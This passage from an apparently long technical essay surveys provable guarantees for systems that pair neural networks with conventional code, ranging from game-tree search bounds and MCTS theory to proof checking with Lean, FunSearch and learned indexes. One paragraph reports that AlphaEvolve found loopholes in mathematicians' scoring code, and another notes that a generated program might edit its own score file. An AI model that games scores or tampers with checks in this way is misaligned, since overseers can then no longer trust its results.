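For γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and ℓ = 1, the limit on the loss is 2 × 0.99 × 0.05/0.01 = 9.9. If results lie between −1 and 1, no program can lose more than 2, so this limit is useless. The program must look ahead 161 steps to bring the limit below 2, and 459 steps to bring it below 0.1. With 35 legal moves per position, no computer could search every line that deeply. If the program looks only one step ahead, ε has to be about 0.0005 to guarantee a loss below 0.1.

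Searching deeper helps in this formula only because the network's estimate then applies to a later time and is discounted more. Board games usually have no discount. With γ = 1, the formula has no finite value, leaving only 2εT.

Both results assume that the program knows exactly what follows each action. AlphaZero does, because people coded the rules, but a program that has learned to predict the consequences may get them wrong. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) proves a similar limit with extra terms for errors in the model and for plans that fall short of the best one. The model term contains the model's worst error multiplied by the sum γ + 2γ² + 3γ³ + …, which has ℓ − 1 terms. With γ = 0.99, the sum is about 10 for five steps and 42 for ten. Looking further ahead therefore reduces the effect of errors in the value estimates but increases the effect of errors in the model.

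The model's worst error is the largest gap between the probability it assigns to any outcome and that outcome's real probability. In a game without chance, a single wrong prediction makes this error 1. The theorem doesn't apply directly to MuZero, whose hidden states need not correspond to positions.

### What AlphaZero's visit counts optimise

AlphaZero's search averages evaluations over a small part of the tree, so the minimax limit doesn't apply to it. That average can be misleading even when the leaf values are perfect.

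Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, give a small example with one player. Going left ends the game with a score of 1. Going right leads to a second choice, between scores of −3 and 2. Going right is better because the player can then choose the 2. But a search that tries both second moves equally often gives going right an average score of −0.5, so it goes left. Monte Carlo tree search avoids this error only by visiting the better second move more often, so the values it computes depend on how it distributes its visits.

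AlphaZero's designers wrote its selection rule by hand, without deriving it from a stated goal. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, found a goal that fits it. As before, P_a, Q_a and N_a are the prior, average evaluation and visit count of move a. N is the total number of visits, and |A| is the number of legal moves. The search's *visit shares* are

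π̂_a = (1 + N_a)/(|A| + N),

with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero. Grill and colleagues compare them with the policy π̄ that maximises

Σ y_a Q_a − λ · Σ P_a log(P_a/y_a), where λ = c√N/(|A| + N),

over all ways y of dividing probability among the moves. The first sum is the average evaluation under y. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if y equals the network's policy and grows as y moves away from it. The best y is therefore a compromise between the search's findings and the network's first guess. This is called regularised policy optimisation, and the weight λ determines how much the first guess counts. As N increases, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

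Frankston and Howard describe π̄ more simply, as essentially the policy that makes the selection scores of all moves equal. Whenever the search visits the move with the highest score, that move's bonus falls, so the scores tend to level out.

The three-move example from the previous section, with c = 1 and 16 visits, shows how far apart π̂ and π̄ can be.

| Move | Prior P | Average Q | Visit share π̂ | Optimal share π̄ |
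|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Move B has had too few visits for its high average, and the search chooses it next. Grill and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence. Their Proposition 1 treats the visit counts as real numbers that can rise by tiny amounts. The move that AlphaZero's rule selects is then always the one for which a tiny increase would improve the objective fastest. Proposition 2 adds that the selected move never has more than its optimal share at that moment:

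π̂(a*) ≤ π̄(a*),

where a* is the selected move. The proof is short. The rule turns out to be the same as choosing the move with the largest P_a(1/π̂_a − 1/π̄_a). Both sets of shares add up to 1, so at least one move has a visit share no larger than its optimal share, and for that move the expression is not negative. The largest one can't be negative either.

From this they derive a limit on the gap between the two policies. For every move,

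|π̄_a − π̂_a| ≤ (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N).

One visit to a move at or below its optimal share can push it above that share by at most 1/(|A| + N). Since the shares add up to 1, a move can fall short by no more than the other |A| − 1 moves overshoot in total, which is at most (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N).

Go has 362 possible moves at the start, counting the pass. After 800 simulations the limit is 361/1,162, or about 0.31, so a move that should get 40% of the visits might have only 9%. In a chess position with 35 moves, the limit after the same number of simulations is 34/835, or about 0.04, which is much more informative.

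But the proof of this limit assumes that π̄ stays constant during the search, and it doesn't. If the search finds the strong reply from the previous section on its next visit to move B, B's average drops from 0.3 to 0.06, and its optimal share falls from 55% to about 27%. The two propositions don't need this assumption. They hold at every visit, for whatever Q and P the program has then, as long as every prior is above zero.

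Grill and colleagues also tested the theory by replacing the visit shares with π̄ in a smaller version of MuZero and training it on the video game Ms. Pacman. With 5 simulations per move, the changed program did much better than the original, and most of the gain came from using π̄ as the network's training target. With about 24 or more simulations, the two were comparable, as one would expect if the visit shares approach π̄.

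People can now say what AlphaZero's search approximately optimises, which they couldn't when its designers wrote the rule. This is good evidence for the algorithm premise but no evidence about the network, because the theorem takes P and Q as given. If P is a bad guess and the averages in Q are wrong, the search will still approach the best compromise between them.

### Does the search find the best move eventually?

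In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT, the best-known form of Monte Carlo tree search, and proved that it finds the best move if it runs long enough. UCT treats each position as a *multi-armed bandit*, the problem of finding the best of several slot machines by playing them. It adds a bonus proportional to √(log t / s) to each move's average result, where t is the number of visits to the position and s the number of visits to the move.

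Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain why the 2006 proof is incomplete. The evaluation of a move in a search tree depends on which replies the search examines further down, and this changes as the search goes on, whereas a slot machine's payouts don't depend on the gambler's earlier choices. The proof needed large deviations from the average to become exponentially rare, and one of its steps assumed an independence that move evaluations lack. Later work on bandits showed that exponential rarity is unlikely even for ordinary slot machines.

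Shah and colleagues repair the result by changing the algorithm's bonus to one proportional to t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), where t is the total number of visits and s is the number of visits to the move. If a move still has only one visit when the total rises from 100 to 10,000, the logarithmic bonus grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the new one by about 3.2, so the new search returns to neglected moves sooner. AlphaGo Zero's bonus is roughly proportional to t^(1/2)/s and grows by a factor of 10 in the same case. Shah and colleagues call it qualitatively similar to theirs, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

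For their own version, they prove that if every leaf estimate is within ε₀ of the truth, n simulations give a value for the root within

δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)),

where δ is below 1 and depends on the depth of the tree. The second part is the error from having run too few simulations, and to halve it the program needs about four times as many. The first part comes from the network and doesn't go away. More simulations in a tree of fixed depth can't remove it.

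They also prove that repeated search and learning lead to correct values everywhere if the learning method is *nearest neighbour*, which gives each new situation the value of the most similar known one. The number of samples needed to get within ε of the correct values grows as ε^(−(d+4)), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the error takes about 16,000 times as many samples. No method can do much better in the worst case, where the number of samples must grow at least as fast as ε^(−(d+2)). A Go board has 361 points, so AlphaZero can learn Go from a feasible number of games only if Go is much more regular than the worst case. The theorem doesn't explain why neural networks can exploit this regularity.

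### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

The bounds so far are proportional to ε, but play can improve faster than that as ε shrinks. Bertsekas (2024) explains why in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* by comparing lookahead with Newton's method, which solves equations by successive approximation.

Newton's method replaces a curve with the straight line that touches it at the current guess, then uses the point where that line crosses zero as the next guess. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1.5 is off by 0.086, the second guess by 0.0025, and the third by 0.000002.

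Planning involves solving the Bellman equation, which defines the optimal value of a situation as the highest achievable sum of the next reward and γ times the optimal value of what follows. The equation is hard to solve because the best action depends on values that are still unknown. A fixed policy removes the choice of action, so the equation becomes linear.

Suppose a program chooses its action in every situation by looking one step ahead using a network's estimates. These choices define a policy. The linear equation for that policy touches the Bellman equation at the network's estimates, as the straight line touches the curve in Newton's method. Its solution is the value the program achieves by following the policy. The network therefore supplies the starting guess, and one-step lookahead performs one Newton step from it.

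Near the right answer, the loss then shrinks faster than the network's error. In a problem with finitely many situations and actions, the loss reaches zero once the error is small enough, just as a Go program with ε below 1 would play perfectly. Further from the right answer, a Newton step can increase the error. Lookahead of ℓ steps is equivalent to ℓ − 1 ordinary improvements of the estimates followed by a Newton step, so it works from a wider range of starting estimates.

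This could explain why a program can play much better than its network's accuracy suggests. Bertsekas thinks that long lookahead has contributed more to the success of AlphaZero and similar chess programs than their trained networks. The theory is consistent with that opinion but doesn't prove it, since nobody knows whether a given network is close enough to the right answer for the fast improvement to start. Bertsekas also notes that AlphaZero plans against an adversary, and that his framework would fit it better if the opponent were fixed and predictable.

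### Search inside the training loop

AlphaZero's network learns from games that the search has played, so errors can also build up from one round of training to the next. This cycle of estimating the value of the current policy and using the estimates to choose a better one is called *policy iteration*.

For this cycle, *TD-M(PC)²* gives the older limit 2γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the network's error about the value of the current policy. This error is easier to measure than the network's error about perfect play, but dividing by (1 − γ)² can make the limit very large. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, it is 990.

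Even with a separately stored value for every situation, and so no network error, it was unclear whether the cycle reaches the right answer if it learns only from the situations that occur in played games. Sutton and Barto's textbook lists a version of this among the most fundamental open questions in reinforcement learning. Winnicki and Srikant prove that the cycle does converge to the optimal values if the program looks far enough ahead when it chooses its actions. Their condition is

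γ^(ℓ−1) + 2(1 + γ^m)γ^(ℓ−1)/(1 − γ) < 1,

where ℓ is the depth of the lookahead and m is the number of steps the program plays out to estimate a value. Every situation must also have some chance of being the starting point. With γ = 0.9 and long playouts, a lookahead of 30 steps is enough. With γ = 0.99 it takes 529 steps. They extend the result to values computed as weighted sums of fixed features, in which case the cycle gets close to the optimum and the remaining gap depends on how well such sums can fit the true values. A neural network is not a weighted sum of fixed features.

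Small decisions in the conventional code can affect whether such a system is guaranteed to converge. Efroni, Dalal and colleagues (2018), in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a natural design in which the program uses the search result only to choose actions, and updates its stored values from the estimates at the leaves. They show that a round of this procedure doesn't always bring the values closer to the right ones, so it isn't guaranteed to converge. If the program instead uses the return along the best path in the tree to update the values just below the root, each round multiplies the worst-case error by at most γ^h, where γ is the discount factor and h is the depth of the tree. With γ = 0.99 and a depth of ten, this factor is about 0.90.

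The two designs can use the same network and the same search, so the difference between them might seem unimportant to someone comparing their code. AlphaZero uses neither design, because it trains its values on the final results of games.

### How much of this applies to real programs

| Result | What the proof covers | What programs in use do |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of at most 2εT | Exact minimax with a known worst-case error | Stockfish skips some moves by unsafe shortcuts, AlphaZero averages, and nobody knows ε for either |
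| Visit shares follow π̄ | AlphaZero's selection rule at a single position | AlphaZero uses this rule, but π̄ changes during the search |
| Root error of δε₀ + O(n^(−1/2)) | A bonus of t^(1/4)/s^(1/2), with one decision-maker | AlphaGo Zero uses a different bonus, multiplied by learned priors, against an opponent |
| Convergence of policy iteration | Stored values or weighted sums, with full lookahead | AlphaZero trains a neural network and runs 800 simulations per move in training |

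Only the second row describes a formula that a famous program uses, and that program adds complications. For example, AlphaGo's virtual losses temporarily changed the numbers in the formula.

Engineers could close some of the gaps, for example by running Shah and colleagues' version of the search or turning off Stockfish's unsafe shortcuts, though this would probably weaken play. They can't obtain ε by rewriting the conventional code, because ε is a property of the network.

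### When searching more makes play worse

Deeper searches usually choose better moves in chess, but around 1980 Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which deeper minimax searches chose worse ones. Researchers call this *lookahead pathology*.

Looking ahead can make an evaluation less accurate. Suppose the opponent has two possible replies and the program wins after either of them. An evaluation function classifies each resulting position correctly with probability 0.9, and its errors are independent. Minimax scores the current position by the reply that looks worst for the program, so it scores the position as lost if either classification is wrong. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, compared with 0.1 for evaluating the current position directly.

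This doesn't contradict the theorem about ε, because the theorem limits the size of the largest error, while pathology concerns how often errors occur. An evaluation function that sometimes calls a won position lost has a worst-case error of 2, and with an error that large the theorem rules nothing out.

At other positions, lookahead makes errors rarer. For example, if the program has two winning moves, it misjudges the position only if it misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. Whether depth helps overall depends on the game. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) reports that later work by Nau and others traced the harm from deeper search to three conditions: many moves per position, evaluations with few distinct values, and weak correlation between the true values of neighbouring positions. In real games, neighbouring positions tend to resemble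 each other and the effect is rare, though Nau's group found it in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether Monte Carlo tree search has the same problem. They invented a family of games in which every position is a win or a loss. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. A player in a won position has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a fixed probability, called the *critical rate*. At a rate of 1, every won position has exactly one winning move.

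They prove that in games with a critical rate of 1, UCT with a budget of N positions shows lookahead pathology if its exploration constant c is at least

√(N³/(2 log N)),

even if it knows the true value of every position it visits. A constant this large makes the bonus outweigh the averages, so the search spreads its visits evenly and explores the tree level by level. With two moves per position, it finds the following shares of positions that are won for the program.

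| Moves from the root | After the winning move | After the losing move | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 5 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |

The gap halves with each level. Most positions in the tree are near the bottom, so as the tree grows, the averages for the two moves become almost equal, and the choice between them approaches a guess. Minimax with the same perfect values would choose correctly by looking only one move ahead.

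For N = 1,000, however, the theorem requires a constant of about 8,500. Evaluations in these games lie between 0 and 1, so they would have almost no effect on a search with that constant, and no one would use such a setting in practice. The theorem proves that pathology is possible, but only the experiments support the claim that it occurs in practical searches.

For the main experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of up to 50 moves for each setting. They ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions and much smaller constants. At a critical rate of 1, more search made decisions worse for every constant, number of moves and evaluation function they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest with many moves per position and a large constant, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared. UCT showed little or no pathology in the older artificial games that had caused trouble for minimax.

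To check whether real games are as unforgiving as the artificial ones, Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess using Stockfish searches 20 moves deep, counting each player's move separately. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the sampled positions. This is a reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that chess programs have the problem. In the artificial games, each position's evaluation was drawn at random from a distribution based on Stockfish's scores, so neighbouring positions with the same true value got unrelated errors. They had also switched off Stockfish's neural network when they collected those scores. Finally, UCT needed help finding the one winning move, and plain UCT has no policy network to direct it there.

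They left open whether the effect occurs in real applications. They advise anyone who uses Monte Carlo tree search to plot the quality of its decisions against the search budget before relying on it. This takes some computing time but requires no knowledge of the network's internals.

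## Guarantees that hold whatever the network outputs

The limits in the previous section depend on ε, the network's worst-case error, and nobody knows ε for a game like Go. Some programs avoid this problem because their ordinary code restricts what a bad output can do. People can then prove something about the whole program without assuming that the network computes the function it is named for, or that its errors do little damage. They still need the algorithm premise, because the code has to be correct, and the assumption that the network affects the program only through its declared output.

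### Advice about an unknown future

A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for b units, but she doesn't know how many days she will ski. Computer scientists use this *ski-rental problem* as a simple model of many choices between a cheap short-term option and an expensive long-term one, such as whether to rent cloud servers or buy machines.

They judge a strategy by its *competitive ratio*, which is its cost divided by the lowest possible cost for someone who knew the future, in the worst possible season. Suppose b is 10. Without a prediction, the best fixed strategy is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. In the worst case, this costs 19 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9.

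Now suppose a network predicts the length of the season. If the skier follows it completely, she buys on the first day when it predicts at least ten days and otherwise rents throughout. If the prediction is right, she pays the lowest possible cost. But if the network predicts three days and the season lasts a hundred, she pays 100 instead of 10, and the ratio grows with the length of the season.

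*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first presented in 2018) shows how to use the prediction without relying on it. The paper measures a strategy by two numbers, which Lykouris and Vassilvitskii had introduced for a different problem. *Consistency* is the competitive ratio when the prediction is exactly right, and *robustness* is the competitive ratio over all predictions, however wrong. A strategy that follows the network completely has a consistency of 1, the best possible, but no finite robustness.

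Their alternative has a parameter λ between 0 and 1, and a smaller λ means more trust in the network. If the network predicts at least b days, the program buys at the start of day λb. Otherwise it buys at the start of day b/λ, if the season lasts that long. With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, it buys on day 5 or day 20.

| Prediction | Actual season | Program pays | Lowest possible cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
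| Long | 10 days or more | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Long | Ends on day 5 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
| Short | Under 10 days | The daily rent | The daily rent | 1 |
| Short | 20 days or more | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

Kumar and colleagues prove that the consistency is at most 1 + λ and the robustness at most 1 + 1/λ. Here these limits are 1.5 and 3, slightly above the worst ratios in the table. For each possible purchase day, they consider the season that makes the purchase most wasteful, which is one that ends that day. The prediction is used only to choose between two purchase days, so the limit of 3 would hold even if the network returned random numbers.

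Trusting the prediction more makes the worst case worse. If the program bought on day 3 after a prediction of a long season, it would pay 12 when the prediction was right, a ratio of 1.2. But if the season ended on day 3, it would pay 12 instead of 3, a ratio of 4. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) studies how good such compromises can be. Choosing the purchase day at random helps if b is large. For λ = 0.5, the limits approach about 1.27 and 2.54, but they apply to the average cost, not to every season. These guarantees depend on the proof being right, and Kumar and colleagues had to correct this part of their work because the 2018 version claimed a slightly stronger robustness than the algorithm has.

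Robustness also doesn't guarantee that using the network saves the skier money. Suppose every season lasts at least 20 days and the network predicts this correctly with probability p. She pays 14 when it is right and 29 when it is wrong, so on average she pays 29 − 15p. Without the network she would pay 19. The network therefore saves her money only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, which she can find out only by measuring its accuracy.

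The same approach works for a computer that has to run several jobs without knowing how long each will take, and that aims to minimise the sum of their finishing times. Giving every job an equal turn has a competitive ratio of 2, the best possible without predictions. Kumar and colleagues divide the processor's time, spending a share λ on the job that the network predicts to be shortest and the rest on equal turns. If λ is 0.75 and the predictions are right, the ratio is at most 1/0.75, or about 1.33. The equal turns run at a quarter of their normal speed, so the total is at most four times as large as it could be with equal turns alone. This gives a robustness of 8, which is a much weaker guarantee than the original 2 but holds however wrong the predictions are.

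### Learned database indexes

A database index uses a record's key, such as a customer number, to find the record's position in a sorted list. The usual index is a B-tree, which narrows each lookup through a few levels of key ranges. In 2018 Tim Kraska and colleagues proposed replacing it with trained models that predict the position directly.

The first section described a program that starts at a guessed position and widens its search until it finds the name. A learned index can instead store an error bound that limits the search from the start. After training, ordinary code runs the model on every key in the list, compares each prediction with the real position, and records the largest error. Suppose the list has a million keys and the largest error is 100. If the model predicts position 500,000 for one of these keys, the key must be between positions 499,900 and 500,100. Binary search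 finds it among these 201 entries in at most 8 steps, compared with 20 for the whole list.

The model's worst-case error is easy to obtain, whereas nobody can obtain it for a Go network. The list is finite and the program already has the correct answer for every key, so the code tests the model on all of them. Nobody has to understand the model or assume that it will do well on new data.

The program needs extra code to handle missing keys and insertions. Nobody measured the model's error for keys that aren't in the list, so the program can compare such a key with the entries at the two ends of the range, and widen the range if the key doesn't belong between them. Inserting a record moves every later record by one place, so the program has to increase the stored bound or retrain the model. With these additions, every lookup returns the right answer.

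Speed is not guaranteed in the same way. Kumar and colleagues note that Kraska's group showed by experiment that learned models can produce better indexes, but offered no provable guarantees. If a useless model had a largest error of nearly a million, the program would search almost the whole list. Kraska's group proposed a remedy in ordinary code: using a B-tree for any part of the data where the model's error is too large.

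### Proof search with an exact checker

In the ski rental problem, the code can limit the cost of a wrong prediction even though it can't find out in time whether the prediction is right. In mathematics, a stronger guarantee is often possible because a computer can check a finished proof exactly.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, tests each step against fixed rules of logic. The kernel checks only the proof, so mistakes in the network or in the code that produced the proof don't affect the check.

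Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines Lean with a search similar to AlphaZero's. It starts from a formal statement, and a network proposes a step, such as splitting the problem into cases. Lean either rejects the step or returns what remains to be proved. The search tries many sequences of steps, favouring those the network rates as promising, until nothing remains to be proved.

Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof uses a network's estimates of unfinished positions to direct its search. AlphaZero usually has to choose a move based on those estimates, but AlphaProof never has to submit an unfinished proof.

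In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). People first translated the problems for AlphaProof into Lean by hand. The two unsolved problems show the main limit of the design, which is that Lean can reject bad proofs but can't make the network find a good one.

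An exact checker also keeps invalid proofs out of training data. *OpenAI Solves (Some) Formal Math Olympiad Problems* describes an earlier prover in which a language model searched for Lean proofs, and each new proof became training data. Lean checked these proofs, so they were all valid, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network can learn to copy its search's mistakes.

Without a checker, experts have to verify proofs themselves. First Proof is a set of ten unpublished research problems that eleven mathematicians put together to test AI systems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that in the organisers' own trials, the systems confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, but only two held up under expert review. OpenAI then tried the problems with an internal model and at one point believed that at least six of its proofs were probably correct,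 but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of those six. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without experts.

### Program search with a score

For many problems no exact checker exists, but a program can still score each proposal. FunSearch, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, prompts a language model to write short programs. Ordinary code runs each one, scores the result, and stores the better programs. It then prompts the model with some of the stored programs to get an improved version. AlphaEvolve, from 2025, applies the same approach to longer programs.

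FunSearch's best-known result is on the *cap set* problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line. In the eight-dimensional version, each point has eight coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 6,561 points. FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. Any two points determine exactly one third point on their line, so a computer can check the set by going through its 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point is never in the set. This check is exact, so nobody needs to trust the language model, but it doesn't prove that 512 is the maximum.

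DeepMind also used FunSearch for bin packing, the problem of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. The score was the number of bins that a program used on sample collections of items. That count is exact for the samples, but the program might do less well on other collections. When AlphaEvolve was used to find a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, the score came from a simulation. A simulation can leave out something important, as a simulation of Bird and Layzell's circuit board would have left out radio.

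A search for high scores may also exploit the difference between the score and what people want. Suppose someone wants a formula that is never negative, and the scoring code tests it at a thousand evenly spaced points. A formula that dips below zero only between these points passes the test. If dipping below zero also raises its score, the search will favour such formulas. Terence Tao and other mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve in 2025 reported that it was very good at finding loopholes of this kind in their scoring code.

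A checker that rarely makes mistakes can still accept mostly wrong answers if few of the network's proposals are correct. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is correct, and the checker accepts every correct proposal but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 proposals, it accepts 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the accepted proposals are correct. Once the checker makes mistakes, the guarantee therefore depends on the network, because a better network would propose fewer wrong answers for it to accept.

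The interface premise may also fail when the system runs programs that a network has written. A program might never stop, or might change the file that contains its score. The ordinary code has to impose a time limit and restrict the program to its declared inputs and outputs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, together with Lean proofs of some of the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release as a broad range of new results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems.

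If each family corresponds to one problem, the model produced a publishable claim for about 9% of the problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. The company says there are thousands. The list would help people estimate how often the method finds anything, which a proof checker can't measure.

Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. OpenAI said its model had formalised the argument for every result in an earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes that statement.

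The warning about errors was soon justified. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three the day after releasing them and revised fourteen more. Alex Townsend of Cornell University wasn't surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the majority that Lean has not verified, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre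 errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

Lean also can't check whether a result is interesting. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examined thirty of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a formally verified proof.

### The specification and the intention

Lean guarantees that a formal statement follows from its assumptions. People usually want to know something else, such as whether a theorem in ordinary language is true or whether the proof in a paper is right, and the difference can be large.

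The formal statement may not express the intended theorem. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at 0, subtraction never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0, and the claim "n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n" fails when n is 0. A statement can also be too easy to prove. If two of its assumptions contradict each other, any conclusion follows, and the kernel accepts a valid proof of a useless theorem. People have to read the statement and the definitions it uses to find such mistakes, though this is usually much less work than reading the proof. They also need to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step.

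The written proof can differ from the formal one even if the formal statement is exactly right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT found the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and wrote a valid proof of the theorem in Lean, so Lean accepted the code even though the supplied proof was wrong.

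In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, with a paper and a Lean proof. These differ in similar ways. One estimate in the paper controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5, so it proves less, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

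Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem, and that OpenAI considers it possible that its models found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore seems sound, but the individual steps in the paper are less certain. A mathematician who uses the estimate with m + 4 derivatives in other work would be relying on a claim that the cited Lean theorem doesn't establish.

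Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve in every case. So no automatic translator can be perfect for all texts, but people can still compare a particular paper with a particular piece of Lean code, as the three of them did.

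### Extending the pattern to planning

In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed using generate-and-check much more widely. In their *LLM-Modulo* framework, a language model generates a plan, such as a travel itinerary or a sequence of moves for a robot, and conventional programs called critics check it. One critic might test whether each action is possible when its turn comes, and another whether the whole plan stays within a budget. If a critic finds a fault, ordinary code reports the fault to the model and asks for a new plan. The system returns a plan only after the critics that test correctness have accepted it.

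In tests with models of that time, the system solved 82% of problems in Blocks World, a standard puzzle about stacking blocks, within 15 rounds of feedback. It solved only about 10% when the puzzle's objects and actions were given misleading names. The critics were equally reliable in both versions, so the difference came from the model's ability to suggest a good plan. With a poor model, the system still returns no invalid plans, but it usually returns no plan at all.

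Kambhampati's group started from the view that language models can't plan on their own, which has held up poorly. The Decoder reported that in 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, writing proofs in ordinary language without outside tools. However, former medallists had to grade the proofs. A model that is usually right shortens the search, but without an exact check, users still can't tell which answers are wrong.

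A more lasting objection is that the critics need a formal description of the task. If a complete description exists, a conventional planning program may be able to solve the problem without a language model; otherwise, somebody has to write one. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models could help experts with this, but a mistake in the description would affect every critic that uses it. Some requirements, such as a plan being considerate to the people it involves, may have no exact description. The framework allows "soft" critics for style and preference, but these only score plans and give no guarantee.

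Plans also have to work when circumstances change. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her form and records that it is ready, and then Oma edits a required field. The record is still true of the earlier draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the form.

Alglave and Cousot prove that a system with a guard, which is code that can block the system's actions, obeys a policy if three conditions hold. Every action that the guard accepts must pass its checks, passing the checks must imply that the policy permits the action, and the system's records must agree with what its components returned. None of the conditions requires the language model to be right. But people have to supply the policy and the facts about passports, and the theorem doesn't show that these are correct.

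A guard can also lack the information it needs. Suppose it can detect that Oma's photograph passed a check, but not whether she has replaced the photograph since. It then can't distinguish a form that is fine to submit from one that isn't. A safe guard has to block both, so Oma can't submit even a good form until the engineers add a way to detect the replacement.

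## Formal verification of systems with learned perception or control

A program that steers a car or an aircraft by camera can't check its perception network's output against the actual road or taxiway, whereas the guard in the passport example can at least read the form it has to check.

*Formal verification* means proving that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification in every case the model allows. The specification for a whole vehicle can be exact, such as "the aircraft stays within eight metres of the centre line". But an exact specification for its perception network would have to define, for example, which images show a pedestrian, and nobody can write that down, as the first section explained. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) noted in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* that researchers had no agreed formal definition of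 correctness for these components. People therefore can't fully state the function premise for perception, let alone prove it.

### Verifying the conventional half first

Engineers can instead work out what the rest of the system needs from the network. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, they prove a property of one component under a stated assumption about the others, then show that the others meet that assumption. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to an experimental system that keeps an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway.

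A camera takes a picture, and TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses it to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. A controller then chooses to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft's response, called its dynamics, determines what the camera photographs next, so the system forms a loop. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

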